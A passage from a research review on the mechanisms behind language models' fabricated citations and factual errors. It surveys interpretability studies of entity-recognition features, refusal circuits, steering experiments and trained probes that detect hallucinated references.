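| Elizabeth Bennet | 0 | 2.5 | 7% | 6% |

If the model had learned no associations with the title in training, the relation's scores would still lead it to name a real novelist, and in this example the most likely one is wrong. These scores favour the same few names whatever the title, which could help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers credited with non-existent works had unusually many publications. However, preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

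Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a similar division in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. They approximated its feed-forward layers with a network of sparse features and traced how the features influenced one another as the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One route ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other ran from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing the features for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the route from the other.

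In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, the general route can produce an answer by itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Given a sentence to complete, the model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, features for sports still promoted the name of a sport, but features for being unable to answer outweighed them and the model apologised. The researchers then artificially activated features that normally accompany a known answer, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

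A model could work the same way when asked for a paper by a known researcher, giving a famous title from the field if it has retained none of the researcher's own. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy fits this account, because it gave the title of a well-known paper in his field, deep learning. Lindsey and colleagues call the title a reasonable guess, but the circuit they traced concerns why the model answered at all, not why it chose that title.

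### Lacking a fact and failing to produce it

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each question six times. They counted a model as having the fact if all six answers were correct, and as lacking it if none were. They then changed the prompt and asked each model again the questions it had answered correctly all six times. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

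| Changed prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for factual and precise answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Makes the request in the voice of an invented persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Describes a weak student taking a hard test, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Begins with three wrong answers to other questions | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked it to be factual. That prompt also contained one worked example instead of the original three, so the difference in format may have caused some of the errors.

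An instruction to be factual helps mainly when the model has the fact. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the models had, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked.

A single false reference is therefore hard to diagnose, because the model might give the right details when asked differently. Simhi and colleagues also left out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. Many references probably fall into this group. Asking again will help only with the fields that the model has retained.

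### How recall develops during training

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on sentences it had not seen, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how often each birthplace occurred. Its performance then stopped improving for a period whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn which birthplace belonged to which person only after that period.

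During the flat period, the model was forming the attention patterns that recall depends on. To test their importance, the researchers trained new models from scratch but made them use attention patterns from an already trained model. When those patterns came from after the flat period, the new models had no flat period. This suggests that the route from a name to the answer has to exist before the feed-forward layers can efficiently learn what to store.

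False answers appeared as soon as the model began to learn about individuals. The researchers tested it on people who were not in its training data. The best it could do for them was to give each answer its overall frequency. With 200 equally common birthplaces, each would get 0.5%, and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) would be ln 200 ≈ 5.3. A model that instead gives 90% to one arbitrary city and divides the rest equally among the others has an average loss of about 7.6. The trained model made this kind of error. It favoured particular wrong answers for people it had not seen, although it was less confident about them than about people it had seen.

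These errors differ from those that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts. A calibrated model would also name wrong birthplaces for strangers, but it wouldn't be overconfident about them. Here, training the model to connect names with facts also made it respond to new names as if it had facts about them. The model is less confident about strangers on average, which is encouraging for detection, but low confidence need not identify each false answer.

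When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Mixing old biographies into the new training data reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it.

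Two studies of larger-scale training also suggest that general components develop before specific ones. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through training and found that attention heads with general roles dominated early, while specialised heads developed later. The model learned facts about locations faster than facts whose answers are names. If models also learn authors' names more slowly, that may be one reason they get authors wrong so often. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined models that continued training on new facts. As their recall circuits formed, relation heads made up a shrinking share of the circuits, while "mover" heads, which carry information to the final token, increased from almost none.

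### Uncertainty in the same layers as the answer

If a model computed its uncertainty in a separate part of the network, that part might still work when recall failed. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, 2025) looked for such a part in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a probe on its last layer to predict the share of correct answers. They then damaged and restored hidden states as Meng and colleagues had done, and recorded both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's estimate.

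If the answer and the uncertainty depend on the same hidden states, a restoration that brings the answer's probability halfway back should do the same for the probe's estimate. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. When the researchers disabled whole attention or feed-forward layers one at a time, the layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

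The method partly accounts for this result, because a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct should depend on whatever makes the answer correct. One layer can also contain many features, so the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be in the same layers as the features that supply an answer and still be distinct from them. More importantly for fabricated citations, the restoration analysis excluded questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. Teplica and colleagues note that when the probe predicted with high confidence that a wrong answer was correct, it may have been tracking the process that produced that answer. A detector that depends on the recall circuit could therefore miss some of the errors that look most like successful recall.

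### Citing a document in the prompt

When the source is in the prompt, the model has to decide whether to cite it, and the reference can be a number that points to the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines that decision in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", asked for the capital of Uganda, and told the model to add a bracketed number only after information from the document. In a matching prompt, the document stated an irrelevant fact of the same form. The researchers swapped hidden states between the two prompts and measured whether an opening bracket or a full stop was more likely after the model's answer.

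The most revealing location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was the same in both prompts, swapping the hidden state at that word was enough to restore or remove the tendency to cite. That state apparently recorded whether "Uganda" had already appeared in the document. Attention heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the network then passed the signal on. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore most of it.

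The hidden state at the answer was not among the most influential. It should have had a strong influence if the model cited the document because its answer came from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies on shallow cues such as matching names, and that the decision to cite may be separate from finding the answer. If so, a model could recall "Kampala" from its weights and still cite the document.

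Their prompts can't fully establish this, because the irrelevant documents named a different subject, so matching names was enough to tell the two kinds of document apart. A better test would be a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the model cited it, the model would be relying on the name alone. The researchers also didn't map how the model found its answers, so they couldn't check how far the two processes overlap.

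The relevant components could nevertheless control the decision to cite. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that required several documents, similar amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

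### How far recall resembles rebuilding from gist

The way feed-forward layers add associations most closely matches gist. GPT-2's hidden state for Sukarno contained the right country and capital along with a neighbouring country and its capital, much as a list about sleeping brings *sleep* to mind along with *bed* and *rest*. The general route also has a counterpart in Bartlett's account, since it supplies a typical answer of the right kind when the particular one is weak or missing. Because the contributions add up, a wrong author strongly associated with both the topic and the request could outscore the right one. Similarly, a sum of partial matches best explained GPT-4.1's errors with recombined pairs.

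Other parts of recall resemble looking up an entry more than rebuilding an event. The gathered name works as a key, and the associations it brings up include specific facts, such as who wrote a particular book, that one could not infer from general meaning. These experiments also do not reveal separate stores for gist and verbatim traces. Geva and colleagues cite work by Adi Haviv and others in which early feed-forward layers were crucial for completing memorised phrases, and the same layers supply associations about a subject. Separate traces could still exist within those layers, but showing this would require an intervention that damages a model's memory for exact strings while sparing its memory for meaning.

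References would be a good place to try this, because they contain both kinds of material. A short prompt such as "The author of *Pride and Prejudice* is" gives the model the title before it has to name the author. But many bibliographies put the authors first, so a model asked for papers on a topic has to write the names before the title appears. The lookup at the title's last token cannot supply those names, and a wrong author then becomes part of the input from which the model produces the title.

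## Features for known and unknown names, and a false citation traced through them

When a user asks for a paper by a named author, the model processes the name before it produces a title. If its hidden states differ between names it can recall facts about and names it can't, that difference could influence whether it answers or declines. Researchers have found features that mark this difference in several models, and have traced such features through a false citation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

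### Sorting names by what a model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with about 7,500 to 10,900 names of each kind. They tested two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They counted a name, or "entity", as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded names with exactly one right answer.

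They acknowledge that these labels are approximate, because a model can guess a fact it doesn't have or fail to produce one it does. Guessing is easier for films, which have six facts to get right, including genre, than for players, who have only three. The label "known" also applies to the name as a whole, so a player counts as known if the model gets the birth date and a team right but the birthplace wrong. This matters for citations because a model may have retained a researcher's field and employer but none of their papers.

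The researchers then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, using sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base models. For each feature j they calculated a separation score,

s_j = f_j(known) − f_j(unknown),

where f_j is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction runs the other way.

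A feature with a high score might respond only to basketball players. To find general features, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. Feature B ranks higher in the example below, which uses invented scores.

| | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Feature B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

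In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best features rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers.

The top unknown-entity feature in that model was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". It was also active on two altered titles, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Like the recombined nonsense words that many students accepted, these titles are made mostly of familiar parts. A feature that responded similarly to altered paper titles would be very useful for catching false citations, but nobody appears to have published a search for one.

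The film and song examples are hand-picked. A better check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so the songs should not appear in that data.

| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the right direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of those songs may share a title with an older one.

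The features might only reflect how predictable the text is, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activity on a token and the probability the model gave that token. For the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than the others, the correlation would be only about √(0.006 × 0.994) = 0.08, and the measured value was 0.067. The unknown-entity feature's correlation was about zero, although the feature tended to be active on less predictable tokens. Predictability could therefore still explain part of what the features detect.

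### Making a model decline or answer

The post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B declines some questions about unknown names, with replies such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each condition. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, whatever the kind of name, while adding the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often than usual. For example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature.

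The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline. The researchers take this as evidence that post-training used an existing signal.

However, these changes were very large, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, the sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long as the original state, and the added vector accounts for four fifths of its squared length. An experiment on this scale shows how a direction can change the output, but not how much it influences the output in normal use.

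Steering can also produce odd results. Without it, Gemma 2 2B answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. With the unknown-entity feature steered at a strength of 200, the model replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it described him as a professional soccer player.

The researchers also altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions. Removing the signal gives better evidence that the model normally uses it than adding the feature does, because removal doesn't depend on making the signal unusually strong.

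The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all. So there is good evidence that an unknown name leads these models to decline, but much less evidence that a known name actively encourages them to answer. A famous author's name might still lead to a false citation by leaving the unknown-entity feature inactive.

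### Effects on recall, and a feature that predicts errors

The same features influence how much a model extracts from a name. In Gemma 2 2B, one attention head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote tokens such as "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-entity feature to an unknown name increased it.

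In a wider test across many heads in the Gemma models, the researchers used a strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength they had used to change refusals. They compared each feature's effect on average attention with the effects of ten random features.

| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more than | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
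| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B, but the second-best such feature in that model beat nine of the ten random ones. A familiar name may therefore not only permit an answer but also lead the model to draw more associated information from the name, even when it lacks the requested fact.

When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it favored "yes" even for ones it didn't know. Steering shifted these answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. The model's answers were thus a less accurate indicator of what it knew than its internal features.

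A model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors. They used Gemma 2B IT, a post-trained model of the previous generation, and kept only the questions it had attempted. They left out basketball players because it declined nearly all questions about them. At a token just before the answer, they looked for features whose average strength differed most reliably between right and wrong answers. The best one separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. In ordinary text, the same feature is active in passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

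### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that explains how recognising a name could control whether the model answers. They used the same tracing method as Ameisen and colleagues, with 30 million features, to map the model's computation on individual prompts. They then changed the strength of selected features in the real model to test each map.

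The map for a question about Michael Batkin, the unfamiliar name in their sports example, shows two defaults. Features active in any conversation with a user directly activate the can't-answer features, so the model declines unless something prevents it. A general feature for first names also helps activate unknown-entity features, which further strengthen the can't-answer features. In effect, the model treats every name as unfamiliar unless there is evidence otherwise.

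A familiar name supplies that evidence. Features specific to Michael Jordan, for example, activate known-entity features and the closely related known-answer features. Both kinds inhibit the can't-answer features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead.

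The weakness in this arrangement is that the name can produce the signal that permits an answer, even though a correct answer depends on a particular fact about the person.

### The Karpathy citation, step by step

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", misattributing a real and very famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

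They made the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their own co-authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name a specific paper by him. Its can't-answer features and two features for unknown names were active, but none of the known-answer features from the Jordan example were. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-answer features, the model invented an answer for Batson too, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention.

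For Karpathy, the map suggests the following sequence:

1. His name activates several of the known-entity and known-answer features seen with Michael Jordan, though more weakly.
2. These features inhibit the unknown-entity and can't-answer features.
3. With little left to make it decline, the model begins an answer and has to supply a title.
4. It gives a well-known title from Karpathy's field, deep learning.

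The researchers tested the first three steps by suppressing the known-entity and known-answer features. The can't-answer features became stronger, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. The fourth step is their interpretation.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a weak known-entity signal could be enough to stop the model from declining. Suppose the can't-answer features have a strength of 4 by default, the known-entity features subtract from that, and the model declines if more than 2.5 is left. A known-entity signal of 1.5 would then be enough.

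| Request | Subtracted by known-entity features | Can't-answer strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Batson | 0 | 4 | Declines |
| Paper by Karpathy | 2 | 2 | Answers |
| Paper by Karpathy, features suppressed | 1 | 3 | Declines |
| Sport played by Jordan | 4 | 0 | Answers |

Karpathy's name produces only half the signal that Jordan's does, but the model still answers. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model can recall a paper that Karpathy wrote.

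### Doubts about the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They had to change features by much more than they normally vary on such prompts to get interesting effects. Activating the unknown-entity features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, although the map suggests that these features promote declining. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from the successes of a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

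It is also unclear how much the model's hidden states reveal about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues write in their ICLR 2025 abstract that their result "shows that models can have self-knowledge", but another version of the paper says only "suggests". Lindsey and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the model guesses what it is likely to know from the names involved. The Karpathy case favours this explanation, because a model with access to the contents of its memory should have detected that it recalled no paper.

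That argument assumes that Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't recall one of Karpathy's papers, but the researchers don't report testing this. Simhi and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes get a fact wrong under one prompt but consistently right under another. Karpathy also co-authored a different famous paper whose title begins with the same word, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". The model may have retained the link between his name and "ImageNet", then continued with the more common title. In that case, the known-entity features correctly indicated that it had relevant knowledge, and the error came from recall. Asking for his papers in several ways would have helped distinguish these explanations.

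### Larger models and a different default

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, which was not significantly different. The finding therefore extends to a larger model from another developer, but it may not require a sparse autoencoder. The title indicates that steering could induce hallucinations but did not make the model better calibrated.

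Separation scores also don't show how a model computes whether it recognises a name. *Localising recognition* looks for a small set of neurons that distinguish known names from unknown ones, and tests these neurons by using them to extract a long list of names the model knows. If the same method worked for papers, researchers could list the titles a model recognises and compare them with its citations.

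Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model got 402 wrong and declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. One of these questions was who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, and the model confidently named the wrong actor.

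Kazei searched 32,768 features of this model. One was active on every refusal and promoted the word "As", which opens the model's usual phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". It was also active on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature that marked wrong answers as inventions. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The search could have missed something because the autoencoder came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

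Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because the Llama model declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. But a high refusal rate doesn't establish that refusing is the default, since a model that answers by default could refuse just as often if its trigger for refusing were very sensitive. Post-training is a likely cause of the differences between models. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

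Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They did not use unfamiliar names. Their unanswerable questions either have no definite answer or come with a text that lacks the necessary information. Just before the first word of the reply, they measured

Δ = z(answer) − z(decline),

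where z(answer) is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and z(decline) is the highest score of any token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". The models leaned toward answering (Δ ≥ 0) on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote declining. Even when a model declined, contributions in favour of answering built up over about the first 80% of its layers before the balance shifted sharply towards declining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer because the correction is too late and too weak.

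This is hard to reconcile with a model that declines by default, but the two studies examined different models and different kinds of question. A late correction is compatible with early recognition of names, because Gemma 2 2B distinguishes known from unknown names by layer 9, and later layers could use that information to decide whether to answer.

When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the correction by amplifying the components that promote declining, unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but mistaken refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The warning in the experiment with recombined words had a similar effect on the students. A small separate network that read the circuit's components did better, reducing mistaken refusals to 12.7% while improving overall accuracy. The components evidently contain more information about whether a question can be answered than the models use.

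### False fame, the feeling of knowing and the fifth prediction

The Karpathy case resembles Jacoby and colleagues' false-fame experiments in that familiarity with a name is used in place of knowledge. But the students' familiarity came from a list with no information about fame, while a model's comes from text about the person. Well-known researchers usually have well-known papers, so relying on the name often works. It fails when the person is famous for something other than what the user asks about, or when the model has retained the name but not the paper titles.

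Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment is a closer parallel, because it examined how people decide whether to try retrieval. People who had practised one problem tended to try to retrieve the answer to another with the same numbers, even though they had never worked it out. The author's name in a request for a paper could similarly lead a model to try retrieval.

Some signals of this kind don't depend on a familiar name. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models definitions and asked for the matching words, excluding proper names. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts when the correct word was "unilateralism". It picked the correct word from four options every time, and produced it in 20 of 20 attempts when told the first letter was "u". Across the models, giving the correct first letter raised success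 on previously failed English words by 50 percentage points compared with trying again.

When people can't produce a word, a feeling of knowing it can indicate that they would recognise it. The models' reports did not distinguish words they would recognise from words they wouldn't, and their stated confidence was no better than chance. Signals computed from the models did distinguish successful from failed naming, and two were available before the first word of the answer. Such a signal could be more useful for citations than name recognition, because it concerns whether the model will produce the right word, but Xia and colleagues did not test names or titles.

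The fifth prediction was that a familiar name would make a model more willing to answer without increasing what it knows. The interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku support this most directly. The model had declined to name a sport for Batkin or a paper for Batson, but it answered both requests when the researchers activated known-entity and known-answer features. Its weights had not changed, so it could not have learned anything about either person. The evidence without interventions is much more limited, with one false citation for Karpathy and one refusal for Batson.

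*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers some evidence against a simple effect of fame. In questions about scientists with a right and a wrong candidate, models hallucinated less when the wrong candidate was more famous. The rate fell from 34.2% to 17.4% for a Claude model on a low setting and from 41.3% to 34.7% for a DeepSeek model. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's institution or awards, rather than a general preference for famous names. But this test measures which name a model chooses, while the fifth prediction concerns whether it answers at all. Models also know more about famous scientists, which makes a famous wrong candidate easier to rule out.

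The prediction may also hold only for models that decline by default, because familiarity with a name makes little difference if a model would answer anyway. Qwen3-1.7B attempted every question about an obscure fact from before its training cutoff, so it might well have produced a title for Batson as readily as for Karpathy.

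## Probes trained to detect fabricated references

The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active for Andrej Karpathy's name while the model credited him with someone else's paper, so a warning system based on name recognition would have missed that error. Researchers can instead train a probe on references already labelled true or false, without deciding in advance what the probe should respond to. Three studies have done this with data that includes citations. One scores every token of a long answer, another tests each field of a reference separately, and the third scores whole citations.

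### Labels from a web search

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag false details while a model is still writing. They asked open models for long, detailed answers, using 2,280 existing prompts and a new set about ten times as large. The new prompts include about 1,000 research questions that ask for references throughout the text, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. (When the researchers tried less famous cases, the models often declined to answer.)

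Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out people, organisations, dates, quantities and citations in the answers, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted both of the last two labels as false, so a real but obscure paper that the search failed to find is treated the same as an invented one.

A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. For a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out for checking, so the errors it missed were all in details it never checked. The test of the probes also leaves out any details that Claude didn't pick out.

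### How the token probe works

The probe takes the hidden state hᵢ of each token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and computes

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The score of a name, date or citation is the highest pᵢ among its tokens.

A label covers a whole phrase, but the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The usual loss for a false item is −ln p, which averages 1.58 over these four tokens, mostly because the probe did not flag the harmless words. Obeso and colleagues' span-max loss considers only the highest score, and −ln 0.9 is just 0.11. If the phrase is true, the loss is −ln(1 − p) for the highest score, so every token has to score low. The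 full loss combines both kinds:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_tokens cᵢ · loss(pᵢ) + ω Σ_phrases loss(max pᵢ).

The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 for all others, which count as true. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe gradually shifts from learning from every token to concentrating on the most informative one in each phrase.

The researchers also trained a version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. Adapters improve detection by changing the hidden states, so the plain linear probe is better evidence of what the original model's states contain. Adapters can also damage the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's output prevented this drop (the score was 71.2%) and hardly affected detection.

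### Better than repeated sampling or asking the model

The researchers mainly compared the probes with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. For each detail, they had the model continue the text ten times from just before that detail, then grouped the continuations by meaning. If p_c is the share of continuations in group c, the entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. Ten continuations with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.3. This method would miss a false reference that the model gives every time, and it needs ten extra continuations for each detail.

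The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Caught" is the share of false details detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| Method | General prompts: AUROC | Caught | New prompts, including citations: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.68 | 29% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.93 | 78% |

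Asking the model directly worked much less well. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B did fairly well on short trivia answers (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long ones (0.58 to 0.68), and training them to answer this question helped only slightly. Their hidden states evidently contain information about errors that is missing from their direct answers.

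In another test, the researchers stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5 and substituted a refusal. The model then attempted 19.1% of the SimpleQA questions, down from 76.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the probe's monitoring is much better than chance, since stopping at random would have left accuracy at 27.9%. However, the number of correct answers roughly halved, from about 21 to about 10 per hundred questions.

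### No separate score for citations

Obeso and colleagues did not report how well their probes detect false citations. They broke down their results only by the categories a standard language-processing tool uses, such as person, date and organisation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did about equally well on every category with at least 200 examples. But the tool has no category for references, so any references in the data are spread among its other categories.

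Citations are only a small part of that data. The researchers list 50 randomly chosen phrases from Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and about seven are references or parts of them, such as "Fama, 1970", a journal name with volume and pages, and *Brown v. Board of Education*. The higher scores on the new prompts are mildly encouraging, but only a quarter of those prompts were written to elicit references, and another quarter concerned famous court cases.

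The method also suits fabricated citations better than misattributed ones. If a model credits a real paper to the wrong real author, neither the paper nor the author is false by itself. Although Claude's instructions required each detail to be correct in its context, and it sometimes labelled a whole clause when the error lay in the connection between two real things, the researchers list such errors among the main limitations of their approach.

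### One probe for each field

Chen and colleagues worked only with references and trained a separate probe for each field. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that got DOIs right more often than titles. They wrote out each generated reference in a fixed order (title, authors, venue, year, DOI), with tags around every field, and ran the text through the model again. Each token in a field became a training example with that field's label. They kept all references on a given topic in the same set, either training or test, so a probe could not succeed by recognising topics from its training data.

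| Field | Highest AUROC | Layer (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.94 | 46 |
| Title | 0.89 | 64 |
| DOI | about 0.88 | 48 |
| Year | 0.83 | 2 |
| Venue | about 0.82 | 4 |

The author probe improved markedly between layers 8 and 46. We would expect this if the middle layers add associations to a name, as the recall experiments suggest. The year probe did best at layer 2 and then declined, so it may largely be responding to which year is written in the reference.

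Chen and colleagues then tested each probe on the other fields. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 within their own field, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields, which is close to chance. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. In Mistral-Small-24B the probes transferred noticeably better, so the separation depends on the model.

The result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is surprising because the fields are often wrong together. If a paper doesn't exist, its title, authors and venue are all false. A title probe that detected non-existence should therefore have worked at least partly on the authors, so these probes probably don't respond to a general sign that the work is invented.

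Such a sign could still exist, because title tokens and DOI tokens differ in many ways, and weights fitted to one may give meaningless scores on the other even if a different set of weights would work for both. Obeso and colleagues' results support this possibility, since a single probe trained on names, dates and organisations together did about equally well on each. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, is a smaller relative of Chen and colleagues' model, and a linear probe on it reached 0.84 on the general prompts. Training one probe on all five fields of a reference would test this possibility directly.

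### A truth probe that fails on citations

If a model represented falsehood the same way everywhere, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements should also detect false citations. Naboulsi tested this on Tülu-3-8B, one of the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the training comparison. The registered plan was to use the 70-billion-parameter version, but it did not fit on the available hardware, and even the 8B model had to run with its weights compressed to 4 bits each.

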